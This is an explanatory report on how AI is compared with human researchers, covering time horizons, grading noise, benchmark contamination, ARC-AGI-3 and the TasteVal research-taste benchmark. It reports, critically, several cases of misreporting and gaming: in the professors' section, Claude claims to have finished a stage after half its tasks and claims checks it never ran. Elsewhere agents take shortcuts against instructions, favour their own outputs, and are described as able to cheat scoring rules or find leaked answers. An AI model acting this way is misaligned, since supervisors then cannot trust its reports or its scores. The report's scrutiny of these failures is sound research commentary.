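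However, a steady doubling time doesn't mean that AI is improving in equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

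### Why a long horizon is not a crossover

An AI with a 12-hour horizon may or may not have overtaken people at 12-hour tasks. That depends on how often the AI and people each succeed, and the horizon calculation uses how long successful people took but leaves out how often people succeeded.

The 50 per cent bar is a convention, and at 80 per cent every horizon would be several times shorter. METR warns that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. An average of 50 per cent can also hide large differences between tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

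METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, which also affects the result. It does this because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in one hour and four hours, and two give up after eight. METR would call this a two-hour task, using the geometric mean of the two successful times. An AI that succeeded half the time would have matched the people, but the task would count as only two hours long. ErnestScribbler found that taking the failures into account would make AI horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer.

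Familiarity with the work has the opposite effect. METR's contractors come to each task as outsiders, like new employees. In a small experiment on real problems in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about seven to 24 minutes. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

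The longest tasks have the weakest human data. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. If those estimates are systematically too high, the best models' measured horizons are too long and the recent trend is too steep.

Horizons on software tasks also don't carry over to other work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also large for real research work. By Naam's calculation, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's, all at 80 per cent success. The METR figures in that comparison are estimates converted from a different index of AI ability,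 so some of the gap could come from the conversion.

Task length is also harder to interpret for very long projects, because people usually split them up. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, since a different person could solve each one. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting several months are similar, and consist mostly of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need to complete them.

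### A time horizon for people

A more direct way to look for a crossover is to fit the same curve to people's successes and failures, and find the task length at which the two curves meet. Write h_A and β_A for the AI's horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H for those of people. The chances of success are equal at the length t* for which

log₂ t* = (β_A log₂ h_A − β_H log₂ h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

The agent in the earlier example has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. If the people tested have a horizon of 90 minutes and a slope of 0.4, their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The AI is then more reliable than the people on tasks shorter than about three and a half hours and less reliable on longer ones.

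The last column of the table shows what might happen if better pay made people less likely to give up on long tasks. In that case, their slope would be 0.35 and their horizon would be 171 minutes.

| Task length | AI | People as tested | Better-motivated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 74% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 36% | 46% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 20% | 30% |

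The change in motivation moves the meeting point from three and a half hours to 73 minutes, although the AI is exactly the same.

The calculation is even less stable on METR's original data. GPT-5 was more reliable than the people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50 per cent horizon at the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AI and human slopes were so close that the formula put their meeting point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That falls to 36 minutes if well-motivated people would have succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks.

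Neither figure is a usable estimate of when the AI stops being better than people. To get one, METR would need to pay people well enough to keep trying and have them attempt many more of the long tasks.

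## Grading, leaked answers and test set-ups

Who wins a comparison can also depend on how the work is graded. Researchers mainly use four methods: they run automatic checks, ask experts to mark work against a rubric (a list of criteria), ask graders to choose between two pieces of work without knowing who made them, or have an AI model grade the work.

### Automatic checks and expert marks

An automatic check is a program that tests the finished work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, counts a solution as correct if it passes tests the AI can't see. Such checks are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they miss anything nobody wrote a test for, such as whether other programmers can read the code.

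METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much these checks miss. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI solutions, most of which had passed the tests, without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Judged this way, the AI models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. Some rejected solutions were just badly written, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

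The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. The AI also got only one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used a stricter standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests in 38 per cent of its attempts at 18 tasks from two large projects. METR then checked 15 of its solutions for five possible faults, and none was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. The maintainers in the later study were asked to ignore that fault, so some of the difference between the two studies comes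 from the rubric.

Automatic checks can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which frontier models had gone from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct solutions because they required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete solutions. Because the errors go both ways, adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the scores.

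Experts can notice faults that automatic tests miss, but they are inconsistent. METR measured this by giving the maintainers in its study 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of them, although on average they rated these solutions as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. They disagreed mainly about the finishing touches.

METR corrects for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 per cent becomes 50 per cent. The correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad solution. If they accepted one bad solution in ten, a raw rate of 34 per cent would mean that about 41 per cent of the solutions were good. Without the correction, the average gap between maintainers and automatic tests is 35 points instead of 24.

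### Blind comparisons and noisy graders

In a blind pairwise comparison, graders only have to choose the better of two pieces, and their choices are combined into a win rate. They don't need to agree on what counts as good enough, but the win rate doesn't show whether either piece is good.

Graders' mistakes make the two sides look closer than they are. Suppose the AI's work is truly better in a share q of pairs, and graders spot the better piece with probability r. The AI can win a pair because its work is better and the grader notices, or because its work is worse and the grader gets it wrong. Its observed win rate is therefore

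w = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If the AI is better in 90 per cent of pairs and graders are right 70 per cent of the time, w is 0.63 + 0.03, or 66 per cent. Rearranging the formula shows how far the lead shrinks:

w − ½ = (2r − 1)(q − ½)

When r is 0.7, the observed lead over an even split is 40 per cent of the true lead. If graders are guessing, r is 0.5 and the expected result is a tie, whatever the true lead. The table gives the observed win rate for other values.

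| AI truly better in | Graders right 60% of the time | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% of pairs | 54% | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 90% of pairs | 58% | 66% | 74% | 82% |

A win rate of 66 per cent could come from a very strong AI and mediocre graders, or from a moderately strong AI and excellent graders. To tell which, researchers can estimate r, the probability that a grader picks the better answer, by having two people grade the same pairs. If their mistakes are independent, the two graders agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 58 per cent when r is 0.7. Experts who judge research often agree little more than chance would predict, so win rates for research should be interpreted with particular care.

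Bias can reverse a lead, whereas this kind of noise only shrinks it. Suppose people's work is better in 60 per cent of pairs, but graders favour the AI's work because it is more polished. They pick the AI's work in 90 per cent of the pairs where it is better, but pick the human's work in only 60 per cent of the pairs where that is better. The AI then wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 60 per cent, of the comparisons. Hiding who produced the work doesn't remove a bias towards polish.

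### Human parity in translation

Noisy grading makes it easier to claim that AI matches people, because noise can hide a real difference. In a well-known example from 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their machine translation system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time, and the difference between the system's scores and the human translators' was not statistically significant.

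In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested the parity claim by asking professional translators whether the system's translation or a human one better conveyed the meaning of the original. When shown single sentences, the translators chose the machine 50 per cent of the time and the human 41 per cent, which was not a significant difference. When shown whole documents, they chose the machine 37 per cent of the time and the human 52 per cent.

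Some faults only show up in the work as a whole. If a system translates the same name in two different ways, each sentence can still look fine alone. Similarly, software can pass every test but not fit the rest of the project.

### AI judges

AI judges cost far less than experts and can mark thousands of pieces of work, but their verdicts can differ from people's. In OpenAI's audit, AI agents examined 286 suspect tasks and a researcher made the final decision, while five software engineers separately reviewed each task. The AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the AI-assisted review.

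An AI judge may also share the blind spots of the AI it is marking, or give higher marks to work that resembles its own. Adding human graders reduces the effect of their independent mistakes, but running the same AI judge again may only repeat its mistake.

### Leaked answers and cheating

Even a perfectly graded test is misleading if the AI has seen the answers. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data, or if the model can get them during the test. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-bench Verified and no longer considers the benchmark a meaningful measure of programming ability. In METR's 2025 study, some agents found the original human solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

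A private test set is the usual defence against leaked answers, but it isn't always enough. The ARC Prize Foundation used private questions for the official scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two tests made of coloured-grid puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although nothing in the prompt mentioned the code or the test. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls this strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC puzzles.

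Private puzzles can become familiar to a model even if they never leaked. A developer can have the model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation therefore made the private tasks in its next test different from the public ones.

An agent can also cheat by exploiting the scoring rule. For example, it might write a program that recognises the test cases and gives the right answers only for those. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such behaviour in its time-horizon tests, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Jaffe and Sherburn also audited TasteVal for cheating.

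### Saturation

A test is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The best model scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. ARC-AGI-1 is saturated too, with ten models tied at 98.5 per cent in ARC Prize's *Results*.

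METR's time horizon becomes unstable instead, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that model's estimate to about eight hours or 20 hours.

A saturated test can still show that AI has passed a human baseline, but not by how much. Researchers replace it with a harder test, often one built from tasks that current AI can't do. The ARC-AGI series is designed this way because its stated goal is to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. Such tests can make AI look weaker relative to people than it is on most tasks.

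### How ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with people

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 puzzle games with several levels each. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions they need. If the human reference for a level is h actions and the AI finishes it in a actions, the AI's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

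An AI that needs twice as many actions as the reference scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and extra credit for beating the reference is capped.

The reference comes from members of the public whom the foundation tested in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once and without practice. For each level, the reference is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. As in METR's task times, people who didn't finish don't count, so the reference describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person. Until April 2026 the foundation used the second-best player's number of actions, but it decided that this gave too much weight to luck.

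ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the test as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished each game. On the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on these games. An AI that scored 60 per cent would beat the average tester but fall well short of the human reference.

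When the test was released, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. This was partly due to the official set-up, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

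The foundation now reports results for both a standard set-up, in which models keep only the notes they write, and one adapted to each developer's memory features. The table combines scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* with one from ARC Prize's results list.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
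| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

\* The results list doesn't name the set-up, but the score is too high to be the standard one.

The choice of set-up changes which model leads and can matter more than how long a model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the original GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted set-up at its lowest reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up at its highest reasoning setting.

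The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fairest way to compare models. ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of special software. With a scaffold that researchers had built around three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another.

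But the adapted set-up only helps a model remember its own work, and people could remember why they had made their earlier moves. It is therefore better for comparing AI with people, while the standard set-up is useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This puts it ahead of typical successful players from the general public, but not ahead of the best players. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game, while people received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

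ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

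## Literature reviews, coding and data analysis

Much of the work professors give student assistants is finding and summarising papers, writing code and running analyses. Until recently, chatbots did a lot of this badly. *Is AI the new research scientist?* (Alsup, 2025) describes how University of Florida researchers took ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini through six stages of writing a research paper with as little human help as possible. The chatbots were useful for suggesting ideas and designing studies, but they struggled to review the literature and analyse results. AI has since become much better at both, though few researchers have tested it against students on the same tasks.

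### Literature reviews

A language model that answers from memory often invents its references. When researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) asked GPT-4o to cite recent papers, it fabricated 78 to 90 per cent of its citations. They also built OpenScholar, a system that searches the literature before it writes.

Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, describes how OpenScholar answers questions using 45 million open-access papers, indexed as 236 million short passages. The system retrieves the most relevant passages, drafts an answer from them and then criticises its draft. If it finds a gap, it searches again and revises. It repeats this cycle until the answer meets set thresholds for factual accuracy and citation quality.

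To compare OpenScholar with people, the team collected 250 long answers written by specialists in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Sixteen scientists compared these answers with the AI's, and the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports how often they preferred each. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) describes the writers as PhD students and the graders as other PhDs and postdocs, so this is one of the few studies that compare AI with something close to a real research assistant.

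| System | Preferred to the human answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51% |
| OpenScholar's search and citation methods with GPT-4o | 70% |

GPT-4o alone lost to the human writers in about two-thirds of comparisons, but with OpenScholar's software it won more than two-thirds. The small model won 51 per cent, which is effectively a tie.

The 70 per cent figure is harder to interpret because the answers differed in length. Human answers averaged 424 words, while those from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447. The graders mainly liked the AI answers for their breadth and depth, according to the paper as quoted by Times Higher Education. People might have matched some of that breadth by writing more. The difference in length would also have helped graders guess which answer came from a machine, even with the names removed.

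Under the formula for noisy graders, if graders had no bias and picked the better answer 80 per cent of the time, a win rate of 70 per cent would mean that the AI's answer was better in 83 per cent of pairs. If they were right only 70 per cent of the time, the AI's answer would have to be better in every pair. That is hard to believe, so either the graders were fairly reliable or a preference for longer answers raised the AI's win rate.

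The study also used old AI and did not test the frontier models of 2026 or commercial "deep research" tools. In Turner's experience, newer models invent far fewer references than GPT-4o did. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes a successor, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps and writes longer reports. Current systems would probably do better against the same 250 answers.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI has overtaken doctoral students at one task: writing a short, cited answer to a question someone else has asked. The AI is also far cheaper, at one to five cents an answer. But 424 words is much less than a thesis chapter or a systematic review, in which the writer has to decide which papers to include and defend leaving out the rest. The OpenScholar team itself says that language models can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature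 Asia's *Computer science* (2026).

### Checking published studies

Supervisors often ask an assistant to rerun a published study's code and see whether the results hold up. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) report the best experiment on this work, the AI Replication Games, in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. They held seven one-day events in 2024 and randomly assigned 288 researchers, from graduate students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to work on one of 12 social science studies.

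Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Members of AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code. They passed everything to ChatGPT and followed its instructions.

The teams had to reproduce the original article's numbers, find errors in its code or data, and carry out two robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion still holds. Three of the organisers decided which errors were major, meaning the errors could in theory affect the study's claims, and which robustness checks were good.

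| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Median time, if successful | 1 h 18 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 48 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Carried out two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Teams with ChatGPT did not do statistically significantly better on any of these measures than teams without it. They also found fewer than half as many major errors, perhaps because they trusted ChatGPT's suggestions and stopped looking. Assisted teams that used ChatGPT more were more likely to reproduce the results but found fewer errors, though this doesn't prove that heavier use was the cause. The gap in major errors appeared only among teams using the statistics program Stata, not among those using the programming language R.

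The AI-led result is weak evidence of what AI can do today. ChatGPT's built-in tool ran Python, but the original code was in Stata or R, so when the tool failed, a person had to run ChatGPT's code and report back. Current agents can run programs, read the error messages and try again on their own. In the journal version, published in June 2026 as *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur and colleagues described the AI-led performance as probably a lower bound on what AI could do.

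Newer tests of agents support that reading. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 221 tasks from four social science disciplines. They chose studies that either reproduce fully from the available materials or demonstrably can't because data are missing, so that poor documentation wouldn't be mistaken for an agent's failure. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, though the framing of a prompt could influence their results.

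Agents can also do much of this work without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had to write their own code for 48 social science papers. Their estimates had the same sign as the published ones more than 85 per cent of the time, and fell within the confidence intervals more than 70 per cent of the time.

Results in physics look much worse. *AI Is Bad at Physics* describes a Peking University test in which agents from spring 2026 tried to reproduce the numerical results of physics papers. The agents easily answered questions about the papers' methods but made small errors in data analysis and simulation, and did not fully reproduce any of the papers.

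Some of the difference between the fields comes from the scoring. An agent that must get every step right fails if it makes one mistake. If a paper takes n independent steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, its chance of reproducing the whole paper is

P = pⁿ

If reproducing a paper takes 20 steps, an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time at each step will reproduce 36 per cent of papers, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time will reproduce 12 per cent. An agent can therefore score zero on a paper despite doing a lot of the work correctly. That score still matters to a physicist who needs the final number and would have to search all 20 steps for the mistake.

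The agents that people eventually overtook on PaperBench, the 2025 machine-learning test, are now obsolete. In social science, today's agents would probably reproduce far more than 37 per cent of the studies in the Replication Games. That would not show that they could find as many errors as the human-only teams, because an agent can run flawed code perfectly and get exactly the published numbers without detecting the flaw.

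### New analyses

A student assistant also has to produce new analyses. SciSciGPT is an AI system for one field, the science of science, which studies how research and innovation happen. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can a New GPT Accelerate Human–AI Collaboration in Science?* (2026), one AI agent splits a question into tasks, three others search the literature, prepare data and do the statistics, and a fifth checks their work. In one demonstration, the developers asked it what collaboration between Ivy League universities looks like. SciSciGPT found the relevant papers, analysed the network and drew a chart within a few minutes.

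The developers then gave the same set of common research tasks to SciSciGPT and to three researchers with different levels of expertise. A panel of postdocs rated the AI's work higher on average for effectiveness, technical soundness, depth, charts and documentation. The AI also finished most tasks about ten times faster.

Three people are far too few to represent a field, and the averages don't show whether the AI beat the most experienced of them. SciSciGPT also had a large database made for such questions. The study is a promising pilot of a specialised tool, but the people who built the tool also ran the study.

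In *Thoughts on AI in academia*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev describes giving nine ideas for PhD rotation projects to Codex, running GPT-5.5, and to Claude Opus 4.7. Rotation projects are the short projects that new doctoral students do before choosing a laboratory. Both systems could browse the internet, install software and run code.

One project concerned MESC, a program that estimates how much of a trait's heritability works through gene expression, meaning how active particular genes are. Gusev asked the agents to extend it to estimate how many genes share that effect. In the prompt, Gusev specified the inputs and the output, and asked the agents to simulate two kinds of data, one in which a few genes have large effects and one in which many genes have small effects, and to measure how far the estimates were from the true values. Gusev didn't specify how to construct the estimator, which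 was the hard part.

The agents took about 15 minutes per project and cost about $60 in total, or a little over $3 for each of the 18 outputs. Gusev would have been impressed to get any of them from a graduate student after one or two months of full-time work, and thought nearly all would run on real data with little or no further engineering.

A consistent weakness was that the agents used simple estimators instead of deriving a full statistical model, and combined existing methods when a new one might have worked better. They sometimes took shortcuts that departed fundamentally from the instructions. They also made many elementary mistakes along the way, such as repeatedly inventing an option for a common program they had been using for hours, but they detected the failures and kept trying. In two of the 18 outputs, an agent used an existing method that Gusev had not thought of and that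 worked very well.

No student attempted the nine projects, so Gusev compared the outputs with what students usually achieve, knowing that AI had produced them. A reader pointed out in reply that Gusev had also done the most advanced parts of the work, writing the prompts and judging the results. The trial is good evidence that agents can carry out a well-specified student project, but weaker evidence about how their work compares with a good student's.

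Checking the work took much longer than producing it. Gusev needed several weeks to read the code and documentation, which were verbose and badly organised. Slow checking can add to a supervisor's workload even when AI saves time overall. Suppose a student spends ten hours on an analysis and the supervisor spends one hour checking it. If an AI does the same analysis in one hour but its work takes three hours to check, the total time falls from 11 hours to four, but the supervisor's time triples.

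Gusev couldn't delegate the checking to the agents either. When asked which output was better, Codex chose its own for seven of the nine projects and Claude chose its own for eight, so they must have disagreed on at least six. When Gusev asked them to rate all the outputs for technical quality and promise, one of two nearly identical solutions ranked at the top and the other at the bottom.

### What professors report

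Most public claims that AI beats research students come from professors describing their own experience. Sokol (2026) collected several from astrophysics in *The Last Astronomers*, a feature in *Science*. Alyssa Goodman's group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had failed for years to separate the motion of a distant galaxy's spiral arms from other patterns in the data. ChatGPT solved the problem in a few minutes, and the group now plans several papers on the resulting map.

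Goodman's colleague Cecilia Garraffo had the opposite experience when she asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Both failed. Claude produced an impressive-looking paper with a supposedly interesting result, but the paper only restated existing ideas in a complicated way.

In Schwartz's account of the particle physics project, Claude ran an old simulation program without trouble but got simple factors of two wrong and couldn't identify which standard checks to apply to its results. Once Schwartz named a check, Claude did it in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know how might have taken two weeks. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, and in a few cases all three models missed the same terms.

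Claude's reports on its own progress were also unreliable. It reported finishing the first stage after doing seven of 14 tasks, and verifying results that it had not checked. A supervisor had to ask repeatedly to get good work from it. Schwartz expected to check a new student's work just as closely, but noted that no student would have delivered a full draft after three days and called it perfect.

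A written log is better evidence than memory because it also records the dull failures. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, a physicist supervised a coding agent through 57 sessions of building scientific software and documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone by running its code against reference tests, and it solved two more faster because the physicist noticed that some quantities were the wrong size. It could not solve the other three. The agent spent 33 of the sessions adjusting coefficients in a program whose structure could not represent the physics, because it treated a smaller error as a sign that it had found the cause.

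These accounts show that AI can do some work that professors used to give to students, often very quickly. They are poor evidence of how reliably it can do so. Professors choose the problem, step in when the AI goes wrong and decide when the answer is right. Successes are also more likely to become essays and conference talks. Human performance is usually only estimated. Goodman's group did try the same problem, but after years of work it probably knew exactly what to ask the AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published Schwartz's essay on its website, although the essay is unusually frank about Claude's errors.

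### The rest of an assistant's job

Only two of these comparisons included people known to be students. PhD students wrote the human answers in the OpenScholar study. Graduate students took part in the Replication Games, but their teams could also include professors, and the reported results don't separate the two groups. A direct test would be to assign the same month-long project to first-year doctoral students and to an agent, give each the same amount of supervisor time, and have other scientists grade the results blind.

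Even that would cover only part of a research assistant's job. In every comparison here, someone else had set the question, and nobody had to collect new data from the physical world. Assistants also interview people, run laboratory equipment and track down missing records. Schwartz advises students to consider experimental science because much of it consists of tasks like tightening a bolt by feel inside a vacuum chamber.

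The tests also ended when the work was handed in, so they didn't measure what an assistant contributes by staying for a year, such as remembering why the group abandoned an approach or explaining an odd result months later. Gusev found that the models could continue from their earlier output but not build on it, and that when asked for the next step, they recombined existing ideas. One expert who tried SciSciGPT was uncomfortable trusting work done by a machine because "I'm responsible for all mistakes."

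Comparing output also leaves out what students learn, which many scientists see as the point of having them. Ariel Rosenfeld wrote in *Science* about "hiring" AI instead of a graduate student. *When Speed Becomes the Enemy of Knowledge* (2026) quotes Rosenfeld's central argument, that students are invaluable in the long run but "their value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns." The cosmologist Minas Karamanis argues in *The machines are fine* that students build the skills for original work during the hours they spend confused.

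This objection changes the period over which a professor should compare a student with an AI agent, not how well AI does the tasks. A student who is slower than an agent this month may be able to run the project in three years. But AI improves between projects too, as developers release better models. Schwartz estimates that models went from the level of a first-year graduate student to that of a second-year in about four months of 2025.

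Students now use AI, which makes the human baseline harder to define. Gusev describes an oral exam in which a student presented a complex and correct analysis, then struggled to answer basic questions about it and could not find the code behind a figure. A grader who saw only the written analysis would have credited the student with the AI's work.

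## Designing experiments and interpreting results

In nearly all the tests of research assistance, someone else had already decided what the AI should do. Making those decisions takes what researchers call research taste, which Jaffe and Sherburn define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark TasteVal, published in October 2026, supplies the problem and tests the other two abilities. They know of no earlier benchmark that tests these abilities separately from coding skill and judges the AI's choices by how the experiments turned out.

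### How TasteVal works

An agent can fail at research because its experiment was pointless or its code was broken, and most benchmarks don't distinguish the two. TasteVal therefore separates designing experiments from coding them. The model or person under test is the Researcher, who describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. It may not suggest what to try next, and if a description leaves out something important, it sends the experiment back without running it. Two more AI models enforce this separation by checking the Researcher's descriptions and the Coder's reports.

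The eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no developer can train on them, but they published one unused task. In that task, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, and the Coder trains a small language model on the selection. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally.

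A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share and filters nothing. The pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would train on the same Zulu pages more than four times. After seeing the nine separate results, the Researcher might filter out spam, or give Zulu a smaller share and repeat it less.

Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, and must finish within 120 hours of real time. Only time when the chip is busy counts toward the 40 hours, so thinking between experiments uses none of them. Researchers see their score on one set of data, but the final result is based on a second, hidden set.

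The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each of the 20 AI models made six attempts per task and was scored on their average, so the comparison favours the humans.

### Two multipliers

The main measure is the compute multiplier. For a given score s, it divides the computing time the expert needed to reach s by the time the model needed:

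m = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so s is the final score of whichever run did worse. The calculation uses the full 40 hours for the weaker run and only the time taken to reach s for the stronger one. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, so m is 40/20, or 2. The multiplier falls below 1 when the model does worse. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, meaning the experts needed about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

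The performance multiplier ignores computing time and compares final results. With y for a final score, it is

P = (y_model − y_naive) / (y_expert − y_naive)

where y_naive is the score of a deliberately weak solution. A model that only matches the weak solution gets 0, and one that matches the expert gets 1. In the same example, the model finishes half as far again above the weak solution as the expert does, so P is 1.5.

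| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
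| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |

Four models in the table have averages above the experts', but only Opus 5.5 has intervals entirely above 1. It reached the experts' results with less than half the computing, yet its final results were only 14 per cent better. Progress on these tasks slows over time, so a model that matches the expert at hour 17 may gain little in the remaining 23 hours. The saving in computing matters more to a company that is short of chips, while the improvement in final results matters more to someone who wants the best solution.

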